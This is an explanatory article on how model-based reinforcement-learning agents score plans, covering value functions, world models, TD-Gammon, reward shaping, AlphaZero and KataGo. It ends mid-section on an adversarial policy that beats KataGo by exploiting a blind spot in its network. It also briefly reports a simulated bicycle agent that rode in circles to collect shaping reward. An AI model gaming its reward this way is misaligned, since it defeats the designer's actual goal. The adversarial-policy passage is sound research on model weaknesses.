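# How model-based agents score their plans: learned value functions and world models

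## The parts of a model-based agent and how a plan gets a score

A model-based agent chooses what to do partly by predicting the results of its actions. Examples include a chess program that looks several moves ahead and a robot that tries out a movement in simulation before making it. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns how to behave from numerical rewards. The agent also needs to measure how good each predicted future is. It can follow a plan forward in its model and add up the predicted rewards, or it can stop early and use an estimate, learned from past experience, of how much reward usually follows from that point. Most planning agents do some of each, and the balance between the two determines which mistakes they are prone to.

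### Reward, return and value

An agent acts in a loop. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent learns using the reward as its standard of good and bad. A chess program might get +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before the end.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If r₁ is the reward that follows the next action, the return is

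G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps after r₁ counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. Setting γ = 1 removes the discount, which is safe when the task has a definite end, because the sum then has a finite number of terms.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A value function is a learned estimate of the return the agent can expect under a given policy. V(s) estimates the return from state s, and Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. These values depend on the policy, so the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one.

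Values of neighbouring states hang together. Whatever return the agent can expect from here must equal the next reward plus the discounted return it can expect from wherever it lands. Written out, this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward for that transition. The two sums average over the actions the policy might choose and then over the states that might follow. True values satisfy the equation exactly, and many learning methods work by shrinking the mismatch in learned values, which satisfy it only roughly. One such method is the temporal-difference (TD) update, which moves a state's value toward the reward just received plus the value of the next state.

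### The world model

A world model supplies P and R. The term is also used much more broadly. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found that there is no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and that researchers in video generation, robotics and reinforcement learning use the term for different systems. For an agent that plans, it is enough to define a world model as a model that predicts what follows from an action well enough to improve the choice of action.

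Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as something that lets an agent return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions from it. In the real world, an agent must carry on from wherever its last action put it. By this definition, the rules of chess and a trained neural network both count as models, but they differ in accuracy. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020), in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, point out that an agent can plan many steps ahead without error when the rules come with the problem, as in chess and Go, while a model learned from samples contains mistakes and supports long plans only if it is accurate enough.

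The model usually has to predict rewards as well as states. Moerland and colleagues consider rewards easier to predict, since a reward is a single number. Some learned models, such as the one in MuZero, predict only the quantities a planner uses and not the appearance of the world.

A rollout is a sequence of future steps simulated with the model. Search means comparing many rollouts to choose an action. When there are only a few distinct choices, as in board games, search commonly builds a tree of possible continuations. A robot with continuously adjustable joints more often samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the promising ones, and samples again near them. It typically carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it has reached. Engineers call this model predictive control.

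### The score of a plan

To compare rollouts, the agent needs a score for each. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that many current planners share. For a rollout of N steps that ends in state s_N,

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N + γᴺV(s_N)

The model predicts the rewards r₁ to r_N during the simulation. V(s_N) is the final-state value, which estimates the rewards that would come after the simulation stops. If outcomes depend on chance, the agent averages the score over many rollouts of the same plan.

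The formula is the Bellman equation applied N times. If the model and the value function were both exact, and the plan followed the policy that the values describe, every N would give the same score. The length of the rollout matters because the model and the value function are both approximate and make different kinds of errors.

When N is large enough, the final-state value hardly affects the score, either because the rollout reaches the end of the task or because γᴺ is close to zero. The score then comes almost entirely from the model's simulation. When N = 0, the agent simulates nothing and relies on stored values alone. It needs Q(s,a) for this, because V of the current state is the same whatever the agent does next. An agent that has only V must simulate at least one step to compare its options.

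Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, so that its return is 100. In a three-step rollout, the simulated rewards contribute about 3 of the 100 and the final-state value about 97. The final-state value still contributes about 37 in a hundred-step rollout, but less than 1 in a five-hundred-step rollout. A component's share of the total can differ from its influence on the choice of plan. If all the plans being compared end in equally good states, the choice depends only on the simulated rewards, however small they are.

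### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to an office. It gets a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and −1 for every step. There is no discounting, and the trip ends after the last step of the route, whether or not the robot reached the office. The short route takes two steps, one to a door and one through it. The door is open with probability 0.6, and the robot cannot tell whether it is open until it tries it. The long route takes four steps and succeeds with probability 0.9.

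If the robot simulates both routes to the end, the scores come entirely from its model. Out of a hundred rollouts of the short route, about sixty finish with 8 points and forty with −2, for an average of −2 + 6 = 4. The long route averages −4 + 9 = 5, so the robot takes it.

The agent can also simulate only one step and use the value function for the rest of the plan. At the door, one step and a 0.6 chance of delivery remain, so the correct value is −1 + 6 = 5. After one step along the long route, three steps and a 0.9 chance of delivery remain, so the correct value is −3 + 9 = 6. Adding the −1 for the simulated step gives 4 and 5 again, as the Bellman equation requires.

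But suppose the robot learned its values during a month when the door was open nine times in ten. Standing at the door was then worth −1 + 9 = 8, and the robot still stores that value. The short route now scores −1 + 8 = 7, so the robot heads for the door and loses a point per trip on average. Its model has the right probability, 0.6, but the rollout stops one step before that probability would affect the score.

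| What the robot scores with | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | −2 + 6 = 4 | −4 + 9 = 5 | long (right) |
| One step, correct values | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 6 = 5 | long (right) |
| One step, stale value at the door | −1 + 8 = 7 | −1 + 6 = 5 | short (wrong) |
| Two steps, same stale value | −2 + 6 = 4 | −2 + 7 = 5 | long (right) |
| Two steps, correct values, but the model has the door open 0.9 of the time | −2 + 9 = 7 | −2 + 7 = 5 | short (wrong) |

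A second simulated step fixes the error because the rollout passes through the door and never uses the stale value. In the last row, the values are right but the model is wrong, so the robot would have done better to simulate less.

The stale value is a wrong prediction, but the robot's reward function, 10 for a delivery and −1 for a step, was correct throughout. A reward function defines what counts as good in the task, while a value function predicts how much reward will follow, based on the conditions and rewards in place when the agent learned it. Suppose the office raises the penalty per step from 1 to 3 and the building stays the same. Full simulation with the new penalty gives −6 + 6 = 0 for the short route and −12 + 9 = −3 for the long one, so the short route is now better. A robot that simulates one step and adds its old, formerly correct values gets −3 + 5 = 2 for the short route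 and −3 + 6 = 3 for the long one, so it still takes the long route. The McGill University lecture slides *Model-Based RL* list this among the reasons for having a model, since the reward may change while the layout of the world stays the same, and the agent can keep what it has learned about the layout.

### How far to simulate

Longer rollouts can reduce the damage from a stale value. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) gives a bound on how much return an agent can still lose. Let ε be the largest error anywhere in the value function. An older result, which the paper builds on, shows that an agent that looks one step ahead with the true dynamics and then relies on its values can fall short of the best possible return by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99. For an agent that searches over N-step rollouts, value error contributes 2γᴺε/(1 − γᴺ) to the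 bound, or about 65ε at three steps and 19ε at ten. But this bound also has a term for errors in the model and another for the search's failure to find the best plan.

These are limits on the worst case, and real agents usually do much better. They still support Sikchi and colleagues' practical interpretation that looking ahead helps when the value function is less accurate than the model, which they expect when data are scarce. They also treat a planner with no value function as the special case in which V is zero everywhere. Such a planner's scores leave out any rewards after the end of the rollout. If the delivery robot simulated one step and added no value estimate, it would score both routes −1.

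*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes two further risks of long rollouts in learned models. A rollout feeds the model its own predictions, so small errors accumulate and the simulated states drift away from anything in the training data. The error grows faster than in proportion to the rollout's length. Search makes this worse because it looks for the plan with the highest predicted return, and a plan can rank highest either because it is good or because the model overestimates its return. The more plans the agent compares, the more chances it has to find one that the model overestimates.

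The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions per step, there are a thousand three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. Chang and colleagues cite both the size of the search and the accumulation of model error as reasons for the short rollouts common in this field, often just three steps. In the steady-reward calculation above, the learned value supplied 97 per cent of a three-step plan's score.

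### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in advance

The delivery robot ran its model when it had a decision to make, which researchers call decision-time planning. In background planning, the agent uses its model beforehand, training its value function or policy on simulated experience much as it would on real experience. It then just looks up the result when it has to act. Overnight, the robot could simulate trips through a door that is open six times in ten. By morning its stored value for the door would have fallen from 8 to about 5, and one simulated step would again be enough to choose well.

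Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two kinds of planner by whether they keep the values they compute. A decision-time planner computes values for the current situation and usually discards them after acting. A background planner keeps improving one stored set of values that it uses in every situation. It acts quickly because it has planned in advance. The decision-time planner has to plan at every step, but it can respond to a changed goal immediately.

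Neither background planning nor decision-time planning is better in every case. Alver and Precup compared them in small experiments meant to illustrate their theory. In the simple versions, which stored values and models as tables, background planning did better, largely because it computed its values to completion while the decision-time planner made only one round of improvement to a fixed policy. In modern versions, which combine search with learned values, decision-time planning did as well or better.

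An agent can also combine the two. *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) describes an agent for simulated bodies that copies its stored policy and value function before each action, trains the copies on three-step rollouts from the current state, acts, and starts the next decision with fresh copies. When the researchers varied the amount of this training on a walking humanoid, the result depended most on how often the agent updated the copied value function. Training the copied policy against a fixed value function helped little. The quality of the value estimate therefore still mattered a good deal, even though the agent used a model when choosing each action.

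### Three questions about any planner

Background planning makes it harder to tell which part of an agent scores a plan. After a night of simulation, the robot reads a value from memory, but that value was computed using its model. Working out how much each part contributes requires knowing how long the rollouts are and what experience the value function was trained on. An agent that retrains its values overnight in simulation will respond to a newly locked door by the next day, while one that learns only from real trips will need to encounter the door a few times first.

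The robot stored one value for each place, but most agents meet far too many states for that. They compute value from features, which are quantities derived from the input, such as "closed door ahead" or "corridor crowded". Learning can tie each feature to good or bad outcomes. An agent could instead compute one explicit summary, such as the probability of delivery, and attach value to that. The two designs can give the same scores on every familiar route and still give different scores on a new one. If the model lowers its estimate of success from 0.9 to 0.6, an agent that values the estimate itself lowers the plan's score immediately, while an agent that values features does so only if the cause of the drop also changes a feature it has learned to count against a plan.

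Finally, intermediate states need values. Reaching the door earns the robot nothing and takes a step, so being there is worth 5 entirely because of what tends to follow. The robot may have learned that value from many real or simulated trips, or it may compute it from the model each time. The source of the value matters only when the environment changes, for example if the office behind the door moves to another floor.

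## A backgammon program: how value spreads to intermediate positions

Most states an agent passes through earn it nothing, like the doorway in the delivery robot example, but the agent still has to rank them. This is hard in backgammon because players gain or lose points only at the end of a game, which usually lasts 50 to 60 moves between people. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote TD-Gammon, a program that began with random values for all positions and learned much better ones by playing against itself. Within a few years it played almost as well as the best humans.

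In backgammon, each player moves fifteen checkers around the board as the dice allow, in the opposite direction to the opponent. The first to take all fifteen off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. A win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken any checkers off.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains why a program cannot play backgammon by searching through every possible continuation. There are 21 distinct dice rolls, and each allows about 20 legal moves, so the number of continuations multiplies by several hundred every turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. There are also more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store in a table of values. TD-Gammon therefore uses a neural network as its value function. The network estimates how the game will end from the number of checkers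 at each place on the board.

After rolling the dice, the program lists every position it could legally reach, scores each one with the network, and plays the move that leads to the highest-scoring position. Its world model is the exact rules of the game. Because no reward arrives before the game ends, a move's score is normally just the final-state value. The first version looked one ply (one side's turn) ahead, version 2.0 also considered the opponent's replies, and the last versions searched three plies.

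### The temporal-difference update

TD-Gammon learned its values with a form of the TD update. In the simplest version, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r changes the value of s as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in square brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that takes the latest step into account. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the agent closes; for example, it closes half when α = 0.5.

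In a simple example, a game always passes through three positions, A, B and C, in that order and ends in a win with a reward of 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values start at 0.

| After game | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first game, the moves from A to B and from B to C produce no error, because both sides of the comparison are 0. Only the last move produces an error, which raises C to 0.5. In the second game, B rises to 0.25 because it leads to C, which is now worth 0.5. A stays at 0 because the program updated it one move earlier, when B was still worth 0. A first rises above 0 in the third game.

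Value therefore moves back one position per game. In a chain of fifty positions, the first would stay at 0 until the fiftieth game. All the values eventually approach 1, the correct value here because every position leads to a win.

A neural network computes the values of all positions from the same weights, so each update also spreads value to positions that resemble the one just played. This can shorten a long delay, because one update can raise the value of a feature that lasts for much of the game, such as a strong blockade, and so raise the value of every position that contains it.

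### Eligibility traces

TD-Gammon used an extension called TD(λ), which uses each error to correct all the earlier positions in the game as well as the latest one. The program keeps an eligibility trace for every position it has visited in the current game. Each trace starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by γλ at each further step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The program corrects each position in proportion to its trace.

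With λ = 0.5, the first game in the example gives A, B and C the values 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so A reaches 0.125 after one game instead of three. With λ = 1, the full error applies to every position, and all three values rise to 0.5. With λ = 0, only the latest position changes, as in the table.

For a network with weights w and output Yₜ at step t, Tesauro gives the rule as

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

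where k runs from the first position of the game to the current one. The first bracket is the TD error, with no reward term because rewards are zero during play. ∇Yₖ, the gradient, measures how much each weight influenced the estimate for position k, and so determines which weights the program adjusts. After the last move, the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

Setting λ = 1 carries a game's result back to the opening at once, but it makes the value estimates more sensitive to luck. Each position's value is then updated only from the final results of the games in which it appeared, and in backgammon a good position often loses to bad dice. A lower λ relies more on the estimated values of the next few positions, which average over many earlier games but may be wrong. The McGill University lecture slides *Eligibility Trace + TD(λ) & Start of Model-based* reproduce a textbook comparison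 on a random walk through 19 states. Over the first ten walks, an intermediate λ gave the estimates closest to the true values.

### Joining pieces of different games

The TD update can also assign value to a route that no single game has followed. After the three games in the table, B is worth 0.5. Suppose the next game starts from a new position, D, moves to B, and is then lost through bad luck, with a reward of 0. With λ = 0, the move from D to B raises D's value to 0.25, and the loss lowers B's value but doesn't change D's. D now has a positive value because B led to wins in earlier games, even though the program lost the only game in which D appeared.

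A position that leads to B should have a value above 0, because B has led to a win in three games out of four. Learning from final results alone would have left D at 0, but the update combines the first part of one game with the later part of others.

The program links D's value to B's only when it actually moves from D to B. If B's value later changes, D keeps its old value until the program visits D again or a network update for a similar position changes it. An agent with a world model can update D without waiting. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, by Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, compares two ways of doing this. One uses a forward model, which starts from an earlier state and predicts what follows. The other uses a backward model, which starts from the state whose value has just changed and predicts which states could have come before it.

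In Chelu and colleagues' small artificial environments, backward planning worked better when 500 states fed through 50 others into 5, since one change then affected many predecessors, while forward planning worked better when 5 states fanned out to 500. They also point out that a faulty forward model can give a real state a wrong value, whereas a faulty backward model may only change the value of an imaginary state that the agent will never visit.

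### Training and results

TD-Gammon learned entirely from simulated games in which the network chose the moves for both sides. Because the simulation followed the exact rules, a practice game was as informative as a real one. The network's weights were random at first, so it played randomly, and games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves. Tesauro says the games still ended because of the dice and the rule that checkers only move forward unless hit. He adds that the dice also exposed the program to a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, a program playing itself might keep repeating the same few lines of play.

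During the first few thousand games, the network learned to hit opposing checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed, and occupy useful places on the board. More sophisticated play appeared after tens of thousands of games. After 200,000 training games, a network with 40 internal units that received only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and won a computer tournament in 1989. Some of the new network's units had developed patterns that roughly matched features an expert might have programmed by hand.

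The stronger versions, including those that played champions, learned from Neurogammon's hand-crafted features as well as the raw board. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 had trained on 1.5 million games by 1993. Against leading human players, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. These are small samples for a game with dice, and the result against Robertie is too close to show which player was better. In 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points.

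TD-Gammon also changed how expert players open the game. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by placing a lone checker on a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon's analysis rated moving one of the rear checkers higher. After a few players won tournaments with the new move, it became nearly universal.

### What further lookahead added

The program chose moves better than the accuracy of its values would suggest. Tesauro reports that the program's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing well often requires detecting much smaller differences between moves. But the candidate moves in any one turn lead to very similar positions, and the network tends to misjudge similar positions by similar amounts. If it overrates every option by 0.1, their ranking does not change.

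Simulation can reduce the errors that do not cancel. Tesauro and Galperin tested this in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* with rollouts, in which a network chose the moves for both sides and a computer averaged the results for each candidate move. They then measured, over about 800 test positions, how many points per move each player lost compared with the best available move.

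| Player | Average points lost per move |
|---|---|
| Simple network, no rollouts | 0.0400 |
| Simple network, rollouts to the end of the game | 0.0124 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, one ply | 0.0120 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, two plies | 0.0084 |
| Best human players (estimate) | 0.005–0.006 |
| TD-Gammon network, seven-step rollouts | 0.0027 |

The simple network evaluated positions poorly, but in rollouts to the end of the game it only selected the simulated moves, and the score came from the simulated results. With these rollouts, it played almost as well as TD-Gammon searching one ply ahead, so a long simulation with exact rules made up for a much weaker value function.

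The best result combined the two by also using the TD-Gammon network to estimate the value of the final state in the seven-step rollouts. Playing every rollout to the end with that network would have taken too long for normal play. The shorter rollouts were also less noisy because fewer dice rolls affected each one.

The last row needs some caution because, as Tesauro and Galperin acknowledge, the same network produced the test's reference scores. A smaller network avoids part of this problem. Its loss fell from 0.0152 to 0.0043 with eleven-step rollouts, and to 0.0032 with more simulation time, which is better than the researchers' estimate for the best humans.

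The program's remaining errors in ordinary play were consistent with this account. Kit Woolsey, a top-ranked player at the time, considered its judgment of complicated positions far better than his own, but thought humans could beat it in simpler positions where they could calculate the answer. Tesauro expected that searching a third ply would remove many of its endgame mistakes.

### Probabilities and payoffs

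The network has four outputs, which estimate the chances that each side will win an ordinary game or a double one. Triple wins are so rare that Tesauro left them out. The program learns each output by TD, as if its outcome earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0, so the expected return is the probability of that outcome.

To score a position, the program multiplies the probabilities by the payoffs. Suppose its chances are 0.50 for an ordinary win, 0.15 for a double win, 0.30 for an ordinary loss and 0.05 for a double loss. The position is worth

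0.50 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 − 0.30 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.40

points. Now suppose that double wins and losses stop counting extra, as happens in a match when both players need only one more point. The same probabilities give 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the network has nothing to relearn.

The new payoffs can also change which move the program chooses. Another move might lead to chances of 0.60, 0.06, 0.32 and 0.02, in the same order. It scores 0.36 under the old payoffs, below the first move's 0.40, but 0.32 under the new ones, above the first move's 0.30. If the network had stored only the old totals, 0.40 and 0.36, the program would have kept choosing the first move, like the delivery robot that kept its old values after the penalty per step rose.

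The recalculated scores are still slightly off, because the network learned its probabilities from games in which both sides were playing for double wins and trying to avoid double losses. Once doubles no longer count, a player who is ahead has no reason to risk an ordinary win for a double one, and a player who is behind has no reason to hurry a checker off the board. These changes in play would shift the chances of winning. The program can update the payoffs immediately, but it needs more games, or deeper search under the new payoffs, to update the probabilities.

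TD-Gammon scores a position in two stages. Its network computes the probabilities of the four possible results from many features of the board, some of which it learned and some of which Tesauro supplied. The program then weights each probability by that result's payoff.

### In what sense a position has value

Hitting an opponent's checker earns no points, but TD-Gammon often does it because the resulting position scores well. One could say that it has learned to value hitting. A programmer could produce similar behaviour for many games by adding a reward for every hit, but that reward can change which strategy is best.

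With a bonus of 0.2 points per hit, a quiet move worth 0.40 points would lose to a hit worth 0.30, because the hit would score 0.50. More training would not help, since the hit is the better move under the new reward. Bonuses for progress can fail even more badly when an agent can collect them repeatedly. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, earning the reward on each approach without ever arriving.

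In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which bonuses are safe. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called a potential, that gives every state a number. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to a state with a higher potential and penalizes it for moving to a lower one. Over a whole game, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is 0 at the end of the game, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot influence that amount, so shaping shifts every policy's return equally and doesn't change which policy is best.

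In the three-position game, let Φ be 0.25 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.75 at C. The three moves give extra rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, which add up to −0.25. If the player could also step back from B to A, they would lose 0.25 and then regain it on returning to B, so going back and forth would gain nothing. A flat bonus of 0.25 for each arrival at B would instead reward going back and forth forever. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in at least one task.

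If the shaping potential Φ is the agent's own value function V, the ordinary reward plus the shaping reward equals the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Without discounting, a move that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 produces an error of 0.2 before any points arrive. If the values also stay fixed during the game, the errors add up to the final result minus the starting estimate. Reaching a good intermediate position therefore gives the agent some of the credit for an expected win early, without increasing the total.

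*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that learns without them but starts with the potential as its initial values. The potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about how much reward will follow from each state. Experience can correct a wrong guess, but it only confirms a flat bonus for hitting, because that bonus is part of the reward itself.

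When the value estimate is good, the agent hardly needs to look ahead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes an experiment in which researchers used a value function from a simulation as the potential and trained a real machine to balance a pole on a cart. They set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counted. When the value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor so that later rewards counted again.

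The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but an agent that is still learning may be far from that policy. Early in its training, TD-Gammon valued some features the same regardless of the rest of the board. One was possession of the "7 point", which is just outside the home area where a player must gather all fifteen checkers before taking any off. Checkers there are useful early in the game, when they block the opponent and give the player's other checkers a safe place to land. Once the other checkers are home, those on the 7 point are a liability. A network with a fixed value for the point would still value it positively, although no reward had favoured it. With more games, the network learned to value the point according to where the other checkers were.

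## Go programs and a video-game agent: what a learned value responds to

Since TD-Gammon, researchers have studied what much stronger value functions respond to, mostly in Go and chess programs and in an agent that plays a simple video game about collecting a coin.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. The player with the higher score wins, whatever the margin.

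### How AlphaZero scores a move

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's world model is the exact rules of the game. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, v, which is the expected result of the game, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

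After each practice game, training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² for positions from that game, where z is the actual result. It therefore compares each position's value v with the final result, as in TD(λ) with λ = 1. It also shifts the network's move probabilities toward the moves the search preferred.

AlphaZero chooses a move by running a tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. After the simulations, the program favours the move it has tried most often. Neither game gives a reward before the end, so a move's score is the average value of the positions where its simulations stopped. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules supply the value instead of the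 network.

The search must also decide which moves to simulate. KataGo, an open-source Go program with a similar design, follows the move with the highest

V + 1.1 × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + N)

according to its developer, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. V is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. Suppose that after 16 simulations, move A has V = 0.10, P = 0.7 and N = 12, while move B has V = 0.30, P = 0.2 and N = 4. A gets 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34 and B gets 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, so the next simulation follows B. The network's first guess favoured A, but the values found deeper in the tree are drawing the search away from it.

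The 2016 version of Stockfish, then a champion chess program, computed a position's value as a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as material (the pieces each side has left), king safety and pawn structure. It examined 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, so its better value function and more selective search made up for examining far fewer positions.

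### Winning by one point or by twenty

AlphaGo Zero estimates its probability of winning and searches for moves that maximize it. Suppose one move leads to a one-point win with probability 0.95, and another to a twenty-point win with probability 0.90. On a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1, the first is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the second 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The program therefore prefers the first move, even though it would win by nineteen fewer points. Its estimate is already meant to include the risk of later mistakes, whereas a human player might want the larger lead as protection against them.

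The same rule can produce strange moves when a program is losing, because a program that values only winning gains nothing by keeping a loss small. In March 2016 an earlier program, AlphaGo, lost the fourth game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, observed that AlphaGo's play collapsed once its chance of winning dropped. It made threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost it points or future opportunities.

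AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning because chess and shogi allow draws. A value of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. A player who needs a win to take a match should prefer the second, but AlphaZero gives both the same value. Separate probabilities for each outcome, like the four TD-Gammon estimates, would distinguish them.

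KataGo predicts the final score as well as the winner, and its search maximizes the sum of a win/loss term and a score term. For a final lead of x points, the score term is

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where b is the width of the board, x₀ is the lead the network expects at the start of the search, and c sets the term's weight. Wu used c = 0.4 for most of training. The arctangent flattens out, so extra points count most near the expected score and very little far from it.

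Applied to the two moves above, with an expected lead of 10 points and any loss being by one point, the formula reverses the choice:

| Move | Win/loss term | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point win, probability 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Twenty-point win, probability 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The larger win would rank higher until its probability fell to about 0.85. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus changes which move is best, and Wu added it on purpose. A program that takes points into account is more useful to people analysing their games and plays better when one side starts with a handicap.

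KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end. The program does not use this map to choose moves, but training the network to predict it speeds up learning. If the program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone does not show where the mistake was, but the errors in the ownership prediction are largest in that corner. When Wu removed the ownership and score predictions from training, the program needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength.

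Researchers now use the map to study the game itself. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by making trial moves and recording how the predicted ownership changes. The overall pattern stayed much the same whether KataGo searched 20 positions or 200.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's value is one number, but its network may compute it from many features. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether these features include concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as any quantity that a program can compute from the position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They took many concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves.

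For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the concept from the numbers inside one layer of the network. A penalty made the formula use only a few of those numbers, so that the probe could not do much of the computation itself. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of the network's training, using positions from human games.

Many concepts became readable starting around step 32,000 of a million. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth of the network's 20 layers explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, remained hard to read throughout. A second training run showed the same general pattern.

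A concept can be readable without affecting the value, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict v from the concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, by about step 128,000 the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn. In a second formula with broader concepts, material began to predict v at about step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important from about step 32,000.

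Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions from different stages and reached a similar conclusion. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in evaluating king safety.

AlphaZero's value function does part of the look-ahead itself, as some of the probe's largest errors show. In the 12 positions where the probe rated White furthest above Stockfish's evaluation, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out captures before it applies its evaluation function, so the function does not have to anticipate them. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures that remain. Probing also showed that the network represents whether the opponent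 threatens checkmate.

These methods measure correlation, so a probe can succeed because the network computes something that usually accompanies the concept. Similarly, the formulas for v do not prove that the network uses king safety itself. The methods also test only for concepts that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games, checked that another AI agent could learn them, and taught them to four top grandmasters through puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a chess network's computation into much smaller features. Some detect captures or tactical patterns, and the researchers class others as value features.

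A value always depends on a policy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined chess puzzles where a network's move output missed the winning move. In 97 per cent of them, the value output favoured the position after the winning move. At the puzzle position, however, the value output agreed with the move output. It had learned to predict the results of the network's own kind of play, and a win that the player is likely to miss adds little to the expected result.

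### A fault that search does not remove

Learned features can also be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

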